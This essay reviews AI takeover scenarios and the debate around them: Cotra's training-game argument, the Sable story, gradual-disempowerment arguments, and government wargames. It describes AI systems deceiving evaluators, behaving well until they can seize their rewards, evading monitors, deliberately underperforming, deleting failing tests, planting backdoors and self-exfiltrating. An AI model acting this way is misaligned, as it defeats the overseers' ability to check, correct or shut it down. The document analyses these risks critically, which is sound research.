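In her story, the unchecked opportunity comes when Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies think much faster than people, and soon Magma's staff can judge only broad results such as profits. Eventually the copies can seize control of whatever determines their rewards. Nobody can punish a takeover that has already succeeded, so a high enough chance of success outweighs any penalty Magma used in training.

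This could happen even if Alex doesn't care about rewards. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want companionship, money and prestige. Alex might likewise pick up goals that have little to do with its scores. Most of those goals would be easier to pursue if people could no longer retrain it, and until then it would have a reason to behave well. Cotra stresses that Alex isn't malfunctioning when it does this, because it has learned to get high rewards in unfamiliar situations, as Magma trained it to. She therefore expects the danger to grow as models get larger and learn better.

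### Whether training can remove the motive

The example assumes that the second system wants something its developer doesn't. Training might instead remove that motive or stop it from forming. Some people had suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience is an especially simple strategy for a neural network to learn, so training might produce it even if deception scored slightly better. She replied that relying on this was dangerous, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a world-changing AI yet fall short in exactly the way that suits people.

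Cotra's reply is convincing where deception clearly scores better, but weaker where the two strategies score the same, as the two systems do once the company checks every task. She thought the training game was still more likely in that case, but she didn't defend the claim in the essay. This is a gap in her argument, because good checking is supposed to make the scores equal.

Alex could also turn out to be benevolent. A wish to help people would have earned it rewards early in training, before it understood its situation, so Cotra thinks such a wish may be more likely than a completely random goal. But curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly would have earned rewards too. Later, if kindness had made Alex less willing to manipulate its judges, Alex would have scored lower, and training would have pushed it away from kindness, or at least from acting on it.

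Cotra had also heard the more hopeful argument that few humans are psychopaths, so perhaps few AIs would be willing to do great harm. She answers that a group that doesn't share their values has almost total control over the copies of Alex, and that people in the copies' position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel.

*Stephen McAleese's Shortform* includes an AI-written summary of an essay by the AI company Mechanize that criticises the comparison with evolution. According to the summary, Mechanize argues that developers have much more control than evolution did, because evolution could select only among whole sets of genes, while AI training makes fine adjustments to a model's parameters. Mechanize also thinks that the recent misbehaviour of AI models looks like human failings, not alien drives. Fine control is a real advantage, but it helps only if developers know which way to adjust.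 The company in the example could adjust every parameter in both systems as precisely as it liked, but its checks would still give it no reason to adjust the two systems differently.

A developer would need evidence other than behaviour in tests that a system can recognise to tell the two apart. Cotra mentions giving feedback on a model's internal computation, or finding ways for human judges to keep up with an AI that knows more than they do. In 2022 she knew of no strong evidence that anyone could reliably do the second. Harms's objection to Safer-2 applies to the first, since a developer who gives feedback on a model's thoughts may only be selecting for thoughts that look good.

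### What experiments can settle

Cotra described the kind of experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red, and then train it in a way that should encourage that ability, such as rewarding it for approaching red objects. They would have to predict correctly, before looking at the result, that the model would do something else, such as approach purple objects. Many successes like this would show that researchers can predict the leanings of training, and a developer might then have grounds to count on a leaning towards honesty. Cotra doubted that she could learn much from other experiments, because the models of 2022 weren't creative or aware enough of their own situation to play the training game.

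By 2026 that was a weaker reason to discount experiments. Two Anthropic models could recognise the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, an ability that a system waiting for an opportunity would need. This supports one step of Cotra's argument but doesn't show that either model was waiting for one.

The same models could barely recognise simulations of routine work, which gives developers some hope. Hiding checks among ordinary tasks would make patience much harder. In the numerical example, the system would have to treat every task as a possible check and would rarely find a *p* below 5%.

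Developers have had trouble removing even behaviour they can see. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, one participant complained that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was deleting software tests that its code failed, instead of rewriting the code. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It is poor evidence that a system is patient, since a patient system would avoid such an obvious trick wherever its developers might notice. But this behaviour makes it harder to believe that developers can reliably train out a hidden motive.

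Cotra expected optimists and pessimists to keep drawing opposite conclusions from the same results. If safety training works, researchers will find fewer faults over time, and the faults they remove won't return, but they will see the same thing if Alex has learned to anticipate their tests. Nobody can safely run the decisive test, because it would mean giving Alex a real opportunity to take over.

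Meanwhile Alex might be helping to cure diseases, and everyone could see that whoever pulled ahead would gain a large economic or military advantage. Cotra thought that a company in this position might need unmistakable evidence before it held its system back, and might never get it. She had assumed that developers would race, and here she gives a reason they might. The least cautious developers would pull ahead, and the naive safety effort would then be the one that mattered.

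A short schedule adds to the pressure. Clymer's title refers to a possible takeover within two years. Cotra thought transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion in science and technology, was plausible within 15 to 30 years, and she gave it more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten. She thought the sooner it came, the more likely a company was to build it in roughly Magma's way, because there would be less time to develop safer training methods and test them on weaker systems.

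### Sable and the alarm that doesn't go off

Galvanic, the company in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, is more careful than Magma. It has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen clever methods that all worked on earlier models. This account comes from the book passages in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a 40-minute video version of the story. Galvanic's new system, Sable, has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and, like Agent-4, thinks mostly in long lists of numbers.

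Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see how it handles hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In 16 hours, Sable produces more than a trillion of these lists. Even if each list were worth only one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all, so Galvanic has to rely on automatic monitoring.

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Sable uses only part of its capacity for the mathematics and the rest to acquire knowledge and improve how it thinks. After an hour it is thinking in ways that Galvanic's monitoring wasn't built to recognise. The alarm that should detect thoughts of escape stays silent, and the training that discouraged such thoughts loses its effect. Sable realises that it could get more done without its restrictions and finds a way to influence the further training Galvanic has planned. It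 solves a few of the problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone, because a proof would attract too much attention.

The engineers are pleased with the results the next morning. They go ahead with the training, which strengthens Sable's plans, and release Sable to corporate customers a few days later. Galvanic's staff never receive a warning, whereas OpenBrain argues about its evidence against Agent-4 and Magma may catch Alex once. Galvanic had already dealt with escape attempts in weaker models, but nobody notices when its methods stop working.

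Over the following months, Sable's copies gather money and computing power, sabotage rival AI projects and cause a pandemic. The survivors come to depend on Sable for medical treatment and on robots for work the dead used to do. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to make itself more intelligent without changing what it wants. It quickly becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out.

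Sable waits those three years because it has an alignment problem of its own. It expects ordinary training to change its goals, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. In the story, then, training does change an AI's motives, but in ways that neither Galvanic nor Sable can steer. This makes the story a less simple answer to Mechanize than it first appears.

According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction. They predict that humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues during an arms race. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where a player can be sure of losing without knowing what moves the program will make. An online supplement to the book, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, adds that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version.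 Galvanic could instead have simply told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

One implausible step in the plot therefore doesn't refute the book. But the chess comparison starts with an opponent that is already far stronger than the player, and many critics are more interested in the earlier period, when people can still test and correct their AIs.

The video version also changes the part of the plot that matters most for warnings by having Sable think in words and run as many separate copies. AI in Context made Sable more like current models to show that the danger doesn't require major breakthroughs in how AI systems work. But the change makes the silent alarm harder to believe, since people and other AIs would be much more likely to notice an escape plan written in English.

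### Whether a fix for a weak system works on a strong one

Galvanic tested its methods on systems too weak to take over the world, then had to rely on them for one that could. In the comments on *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's view compared this to raising a dragon inside a city. The keepers learn to handle the dragon while it is small, but their methods have to work the first time they are used on a dragon that could burn the city down. The defender argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up.

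A critic replied that the situations before and after an AI is able to take over are different but might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The same reply appears in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The defender answered by imagining that two dozen things change once an AI is able to take over. Perhaps 12 of them show up early in weaker systems, where developers notice them, and developers anticipate another six, which still leaves six that nobody has prepared for.

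Those numbers are only an illustration, and they don't answer the critic's point that someone has to say which changes would defeat which safety methods. The critic agreed that one change is frightening. AIs working against their developers may behave well only until they have enough power to win, as Cotra argued. But scheming is probably easier than taking over the world, so researchers should be able to find and study schemers that are too weak to succeed. If developers tried many remedies for reward hacking, found some that worked well, and then scaled up slowly until AIs could replace AI researchers, the critic would expect the remedies to keep working through one more tenfold increase in effective computing power.

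On this view, the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. One commenter argued that if AIs roughly as good as humans existed for three years before wildly superhuman ones, the world would be very different by the time the superhuman ones arrived, and estimated that a takeover would then be a third as likely.

The defender doubted that anyone would use the time well. Sonnet was already deleting tests, and nobody had paused work on more capable models to fix the problem first. The critic was describing what gradual progress would make possible, and hadn't claimed that anyone would pause. So the two disagree less about the present than they seem to. The critic's hopeful case depends on patient testing and slow scaling, and a company with a rival two months behind has little time for either.

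### How much Sable depends on a race

Competition plays little part in Galvanic's fatal night. In another part of the supplement, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the company fairly cautious to give Sable a challenge. If Galvanic had taken no precautions, readers might have thought that Sable escaped only because the writers were cynical about AI companies. They believe the most reckless real companies would be much worse than Galvanic, and that those companies are the ones that matter, because superintelligence still gets built if three responsible companies decide it is too dangerous and a fourth goes ahead.

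They also think that executives who argue "Better me than them!" take only the precautions that don't slow them down. Their guess is that this is less caution than Galvanic shows. In their account, the race explains why somebody builds superintelligence and why they do it carelessly, but not why superintelligence is dangerous. As *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises the book, even a safety-focused Western company would cause human extinction if it built superintelligence with current or foreseeable methods, which is why the authors want a verified halt everywhere. They say in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time can help, but only if humanity uses it to change course.

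The critic of the dragon comparison has more reason than Yudkowsky and Soares to worry about the race itself. If testing on weaker systems can produce methods that still work on stronger ones, a company that cuts its testing short because of a rival may end up with a dangerous system instead of a safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares think ending the race would not be enough if one careful company carried on.

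On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that groups of OpenAI's agents had broken loose that summer, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and gone on to hack other companies. Sable's copies behave much like this after their release. Sable's first night is less similar, because people found out about the agents within months, while Sable gives up a famous proof to avoid close scrutiny.

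## Scenarios with no single decision to continue

Sable wins because it hides what it is doing. In some other scenarios, nobody hides anything and no AI needs to plot. Firms and governments hand work to AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or faster, without ever making a single decision about whether to continue, until people can no longer control the result.

### Getting what can be measured

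In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an early version of such a scenario. He starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning depends on quick results, so Christiano expects AI to get much better at achieving easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes, than at achieving the goals behind them, such as less crime.

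At first, pursuing measurable goals also serves the purposes behind them. Companies use AI to raise profits, initially mostly by serving customers but eventually mostly by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces eventually raise the public's sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors get richer on paper, while their advisers falsely persuade them that their money is changing the world.

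For a while, people notice these problems and fix them with better measures or outright bans. But as the economy gets more complicated, designing the fixes becomes too hard for human reasoning, so it also requires trial and error by AI. For example, a government that uses AI to look for misleading police statistics has to score that AI on something, perhaps the number of errors it reports, which creates the same problem again.

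Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would feel uneasy and might support populist reforms, but badly aimed ones. Educated people would disagree in good faith, because incomes really would be rising and AI's influence would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed AI sharply would soon fall behind economically and militarily. It would also look like a failure by comparison, because AI in other countries would be pursuing easily measured goals, including looking prosperous.

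The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, and is closer to Cotra's story about Alex. In it, Christiano argues that people may not agree to an expensive response until they have had a clear warning shot, but that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one.

### The production web

Christiano says little about which companies would do what. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, filled in a sequence of events in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

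His story begins with a program that studies a company's cash flow and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that automate less begin to fall behind, so they automate more. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and materials, can close deals faster than anyone else, and they trade more and more with one another. Critch calls this network the *production web*. Within a few years it needs nothing from companies outside it, and most of its firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

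Goods become extremely cheap. Worried board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. Nobody can bring a good legal case, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, including drinking water and oxygen.

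Critch then tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and once more with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, governments respond by demanding detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. Some people ask for the whole system to be shut down, but governments find they can't do this without a civil war.

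Critch's main point is that the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and anyone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Likewise, he thinks correcting or closing a single company wouldn't stop the production web, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a single power taking over the world.

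### Why institutions have needed people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that these institutions can't run without people. If AI becomes a more competitive alternative in almost every role, including artist and companion, that reason disappears. The researchers argue that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without any system seeking power.

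Companies have to pay the workers they need, and what those workers buy determines what is worth making. Once machines do the work, wages stop, and people's spending has less influence on what companies produce.

Culture has also depended on people, because a movement that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would die out with them. The ideas that lasted were therefore mostly ones that let people survive. AI can produce and spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them are doing well.

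Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a bad government has some reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. States funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a state that taxed automated companies and used AI to do the work of officials and soldiers would have even less.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. When tax revenue comes from automated companies instead of wages, ministers have more reason to listen to the companies. The companies can pay for AI-made entertainment and news that presents handing over more decisions as progress. Voters who believe this support fewer limits on automation, and wages fall further. The process can also run the other way, with rich and well-informed voters protecting their income, so the argument depends on which part weakens first.

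### A firm that keeps its reviewers

To see how competitive pressure works on a well-meaning company, suppose two firms of the same size, Alder and Birch, process insurance claims. Both use AI that handles a claim for $10. They also pay a person $5 to review each decision, which adds a day.

Birch stops reviewing. Its mistakes cost it an average of $2 a claim in refunds, so a claim costs Birch $12, compared with $15 for Alder. The mistakes also cost other people $4 a claim, mostly claimants who should have been paid and never find out. Counting everyone's losses, a claim costs $16 at Birch and $15 at Alder. The review is worth having, but Alder pays for all of it and gets back only $2 of the $6 a claim that the review saves.

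If a tenth of Alder's remaining customers leave every three months for a cheaper, faster service, Alder loses about a third of its customers in a year. Its board then decides to review only one claim in ten, which cuts the cost to $12.30 and keeps the company in business. A year or two later, someone points out that the remaining reviews rarely find anything serious and that dropping them would save another 30 cents.

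No one at Alder has been reckless. If the board had refused, customers would have kept moving to Birch, the company would have failed, and its reviews would have ended.

### A warning that is only a trend

The share of claims that a person checks falls from 100% to 50% when Birch stops, then to 33% over the following year as customers move, and to about 3% when Alder cuts back. There has been no accident, and the figures that companies like to publish have improved, since prices are lower and payments are faster. A warning sign in these scenarios is a number that has been falling for several years, and it may be hard to find because nobody has to collect it.

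The line would also look the same if dropping the review were harmless. Suppose the AI is better than assumed, and its mistakes cost outsiders $1 a claim instead of $4. An unreviewed claim then costs $13 in total, less than the $15 for a reviewed one, and both firms are right to drop the review. The share of reviewed claims still falls from 100% to 3%. To tell the harmful case from the harmless one, someone has to carefully check a sample of old decisions, and the people who used to do that have lost their jobs.

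Even someone who knew that the harm was $4 would have trouble acting alone. Alder has already tried. Birch would have to give up $3 a claim for no benefit to itself, and a customer who chose the careful firm would pay more to protect strangers. A regulator can do better by requiring both firms to review every claim, because then neither loses business to the other. This works only if the rule covers all the competitors. It fails when a foreign firm offers the same service for $12, which is the problem that the stricter countries face in Critch's scenario.

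### How this differs from a takeover by one system

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee can take Agent-4 out of service with six votes. A committee worried about the production web would have no single system to shut down, because closing one company would send its customers to another. Checking for lies wouldn't settle the matter either, since the AI at Birch may be completely honest and do exactly what Birch asks.

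The competitive pressure also differs. OpenBrain fears that China will gain control of the future, while Alder fears losing a tenth of its customers by the spring, and nobody there thinks about the future of humanity. A pause of a few months would help OpenBrain's researchers investigate, but Alder would face the same prices afterward.

These scenarios also need time for AI to spread through the whole economy. If progress is fast enough, Christiano expects the same basic problems to occur inside a single AI company, since it would have dangerous systems before it had sold them widely. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, the story would look more like *AI 2027*. Slow progress doesn't rule out a takeover. In the second half of his essay, influence-seeking systems spread through an automated economy and turn on people during a war or some other crisis, when nobody can repair the damage.

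### Whether owners and voters could still take charge

Christiano raised one of the main objections to Critch's story. He couldn't see how shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI really worked for them. A company could compete as hard as its rivals and still give its shareholders the proceeds. Its AI chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading.

Christiano also thought that looking after people would be only a small competitive disadvantage. In his example, most of the world reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the group's wealth grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900-fold,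 so its share falls by closer to a third. By either estimate, the group still becomes thousands of times richer.

Critch answered by describing a board that holds regular meetings with its AI chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Boards at other companies do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement that would let them stop together.

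Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and his remedy is better alignment. He and Critch disagree partly over the word "misaligned", but also over which research to fund next. Christiano would fund work on making AI do what its user wants, and Critch would fund work on agreements between companies and countries. The example of the claims firms gives Critch some support, since an AI that obeyed Birch perfectly would still do nothing for the claimants, because Birch doesn't bear their losses.

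Governments exist partly to deal with losses of this kind, and another participant in the discussion thought they would. The United States, its main allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and they regulate companies over harms much smaller than extinction. If their AI advisers told them truthfully that everyone was about to die, these governments would have the motive and the power to force a slowdown. This is a strong reply to the end of Critch's story, but a weaker one to the earlier stages, when the advisers could truthfully report only that a shrinking share of decisions was being reviewed.

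Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and other assets, and AI can invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. Davidson accepts that most people could lose nearly all their influence this way, but he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs when truthful AI could warn them. He guesses that all of humanity losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans, or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

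Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is different from controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a great deal of control over it and now has almost none. Kulveit expects the AI that runs a ministry to serve the ministry, and whoever is nominally in charge to approve what it does. An AI that served the president personally would avoid this, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. One of his co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and then lets their AI take over.

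The example of the king supports Kulveit's argument less than it seems to. As a critic pointed out, Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Those kings noticed that they were losing power and resisted. Later kings lost power more quietly, after everyone had seen what happened to kings who fought back.

Davidson also thinks people can fix a slow problem as it appears, with better evidence and better AI to help them, so he would leave most of the work until later. That is reasonable if the remedies stay available. In the claims business, a law requiring human review would cost the least at the start, while both firms still employ reviewers, but the evidence of harm is also weakest then.

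He then builds the strongest version of the scenario he can, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People choose assistants that flatter them and play down what humanity is losing. Those who insist on honest AI disapprove of the whole business and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version undermines his own point about truthful advisers, because they help only people who are willing to hear bad news.

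Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and perhaps fight over AI well before machines can replace them. The criticism applies less to Christiano and Critch, who both include a backlash and give reasons why it might fail.

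Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, and compares this to a bank run, in which a rumour can ruin a sound bank. A trend could therefore provoke a reaction without any incident. If a newspaper reported that humans now look at only 3% of insurance claims, the public might demand a law within weeks. They would probably demand it just as loudly whether the mistakes were costing claimants $1 or $4.

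## Scenario sets and games made for governments

Whether people react to a warning depends partly on what else is happening at the time, and a single story can show only one set of circumstances. To address this, some think tanks that advise governments write several contrasting futures, while others give officials and experts an invented crisis and ask what they would do.

### The race in CFG's five futures

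The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked on its five scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Twenty outside experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and CFG excluded anyone with a direct tie to industry. During the project, the British government published AI scenarios for 2030 that combined uncertainties in a similar way, which CFG took as support for its method. Those scenarios came before the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios.

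An invented company called FrontierAI leads American AI development in all five scenarios. In two of them, the rivalry between the United States and China stays limited. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, and by late 2026 officials no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. In "Big AI", a shortage of chips leaves Chinese companies more than a year behind, and AI agents are very profitable but don't decide wars. American companies compete fiercely at first but later care more about keeping customers than about building smarter systems, and the five largest are rumoured to have quietly divided up the market.

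"Arms race" describes intense rivalry but few warning signs. In 2026 the American President starts a secret project with the three leading companies, and China merges its own companies into a consortium. China steals FrontierAI's models in 2027, and the two countries then attack the power supplies of each other's data centres. By 2028 neither has a plan for managing an intelligence explosion, and safety is no longer on the agenda. China proposes a pause on military AI, tied to its demands over Taiwan, and the United States refuses because it couldn't check that China was complying. One ending is a war over Taiwan. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads both governments to pause some military programmes and let foreign auditors into their data centres and chip factories, mainly because they fear each other rather than AI.

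"Take-off" includes a scene similar to one in *AI 2027*. In September 2027, a small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy because the company's AI systems almost never break its guidelines, although older models often did. The team suspects that the systems have learned to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Executives dismiss the concern because the systems work and progress is speeding up. Researchers who keep asking questions get poor performance reviews or wait longer for security clearances, and most of them stop asking.

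FrontierAI's executives decide to carry on in both endings of "Take-off". In one, the AIs mostly look after people, who become rich but lose much of their say in what happens. In the other, the AIs have been waiting for a chance to take over, and do so in 2032. The outcome depends on what the AIs intend, which nobody at the company could establish.

### An incident that people can understand

"Diplomacy" is the only scenario in which governments respond to a warning about AI itself, and they ignore the first such warning. In 2026 a safety-conscious American developer reports that one of its models has begun seeking power and nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but the result is too technical to hold policymakers' attention.

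In September 2027, FrontierAI releases an AI agent called Nova. Months earlier, while helping the company's engineers with cybersecurity, Nova had hidden several backdoors in FrontierAI's systems. After the release, a user keeps telling it to make money fast by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of its backdoors, copies itself to rented servers and starts running scams. It makes about $140,000 before researchers at a non-profit recognise its writing style in the scam messages and the authorities shut it down.

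The sum is trivial, but everyone can understand what happened. The President asks American companies to pause further releases, and AI safety becomes the top diplomatic priority within weeks. Countries agree to pay for joint safety research. Developers then return to building more capable systems, with better security and more spending on alignment.

In February 2029 another American company, EthosAI, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and the company fears that a single success could help terrorists build a biological weapon. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filters, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including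 models that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a system while it is still in training.

The two presidents agree to restrict the release of more capable models but let companies keep developing them. Each country can see what the other releases, but neither can rule out that the other has a hidden laboratory. Their agreement therefore reduces the danger from terrorists but does much less about the danger from training. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty with licences and inspections follows. In the other, FrontierAI persuades a new American president in 2031 that the country needs its latest system to stay ahead. The government approves a limited one-year trial, and China starts its own trial within days.

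EthosAI also asks the government to slow down in "Take-off", but nobody listens. In "Diplomacy", the public has already seen Nova steal money, and Washington and Beijing have a hotline for AI emergencies. In "Take-off", both governments are backing their leading companies as national champions. Comparisons like this are the main advantage of writing several futures together, though too much differs between these two to attribute the different responses to Nova alone.

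CFG also chose these responses in advance and lists them among the assumptions at the start of each scenario. "Diplomacy" assumes that a crisis leads to international cooperation, and "Take-off" assumes that the race overrides safety. Governments in "Take-off" refuse to accept any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage. The scenarios show what could follow from these assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are right.

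CFG considered making the central question one of its main variables. According to its account of the method, its original 25 drivers included a leading company crossing a safety threshold that should, at least in theory, force it to pause. CFG was very unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on. It left the driver out of its final nine because crossing the threshold seemed to matter mainly through its effect on other things, such as the chance of a treaty. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, so none of its futures has two governments racing because they overestimate what AI can do.

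CFG first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but it added the standoff ending after outside experts argued that countries might act more cautiously. Some of these critics had ties to *AI 2027*. CFG's panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Daan Juijn, one of CFG's writers, commented on a draft of it. In both works, Chinese spies put off stealing an American model because they expect to get only one chance. Given the overlap between the two groups, this similarity doesn't show that they reached the same conclusion independently.

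RAND, a non-profit American research organisation that often works for the government, has a set of eight scenarios for AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes one called "The Corked Bottle", in which several rival countries and companies halt AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

### Intelligence Rising

The designers of a game choose the starting position and the rules, but the players make the decisions. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The teams compete to develop advanced AI and try to collect the resources it requires, mainly researchers, computing power and data.

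By 2024 the game's organizers had run 43 sessions. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports their finding that a race "generally emerges" between the technology firms, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying an AI that could transform the world. The developers said they had grown more worried about this over time. Cutting off the chip supply slowed AI down in the games but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

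These are the judgements of experienced facilitators, and "generally" could mean that firms raced in 25 of the games or in 42. The developers also built the game to resemble a race, partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. Players who are given rival teams and a technology to compete for are likely to race.

How firms treated governments is more interesting, because firms can race without misleading officials. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells the President that its AIs are fully obedient, although its own tests were inconclusive. That part of the story is more believable because players seem to have done something similar. The military attacks also matter, because OpenBrain's executives want a bigger lead for safety's sake, and in these games a bigger lead sometimes got the leader attacked.

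### RAND's crisis committees

In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 players usually act as senior members of the American government meeting to advise the President, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the facilitator gives them new information, which usually makes the crisis worse. There are no opposing teams, and China does only what the designers have written, so the exercises show what Americans expect of China but not how China would respond to them.

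*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first of several RAND reports with that title, describes six runs of a scenario about the race to AGI. Players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help.

The players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would were more willing to act aggressively and bypass the government's normal procedures. They all had the same briefing, so the disagreement came from what they already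 believed about AI and China. If a real committee reacts like this, its decision may depend heavily on who is on it.

The players also had trouble judging the company's claim, because a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. In the meantime, they often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and giving companies access to sensitive government data, all of which would speed up the race before anyone knew whether the claim was true.

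*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), another report from the series, describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a huge cyberattack. An unknown attacker has taken control of robots, drones, driverless cars, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and are spreading around the world.

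In the first half, the players argued mostly about who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a fight over Taiwan. If it was an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They couldn't do both, but they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected.

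A warning shot can fail even when it is deadly and everyone sees it, because people may blame a rival for it. Nova's crime in "Diplomacy" leads to cooperation because investigators establish that an AI did it. The RAND players were not sure at first that an AI was responsible, and a government already racing China would readily suspect China. If it retaliates in the first week, China may be unwilling to help in the second.

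These exercises involve fewer officials than their format suggests. Smith and colleagues list 50 players across the four runs. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run were government people, compared with one of the 12 in another. The players included former deputy secretaries and serving officials from the intelligence community and several departments, so some had experience of such meetings.

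Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs in which 119 players, including senior officials, had to deal with a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, hosted a day of scenario exercises with the Canadian think tank CIGI in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

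### The exercises behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, including about 25 sessions that informed *AI 2027*. Each session lasts four hours and has eight to 14 players. According to the project's *About Us* page, past players include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The game starts in April 2027 in the scenario's timeline. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it and is close behind. The group chose this date because it is the last point at which its story feels anything like a solid prediction. The group thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before then and will consider extreme measures afterwards.

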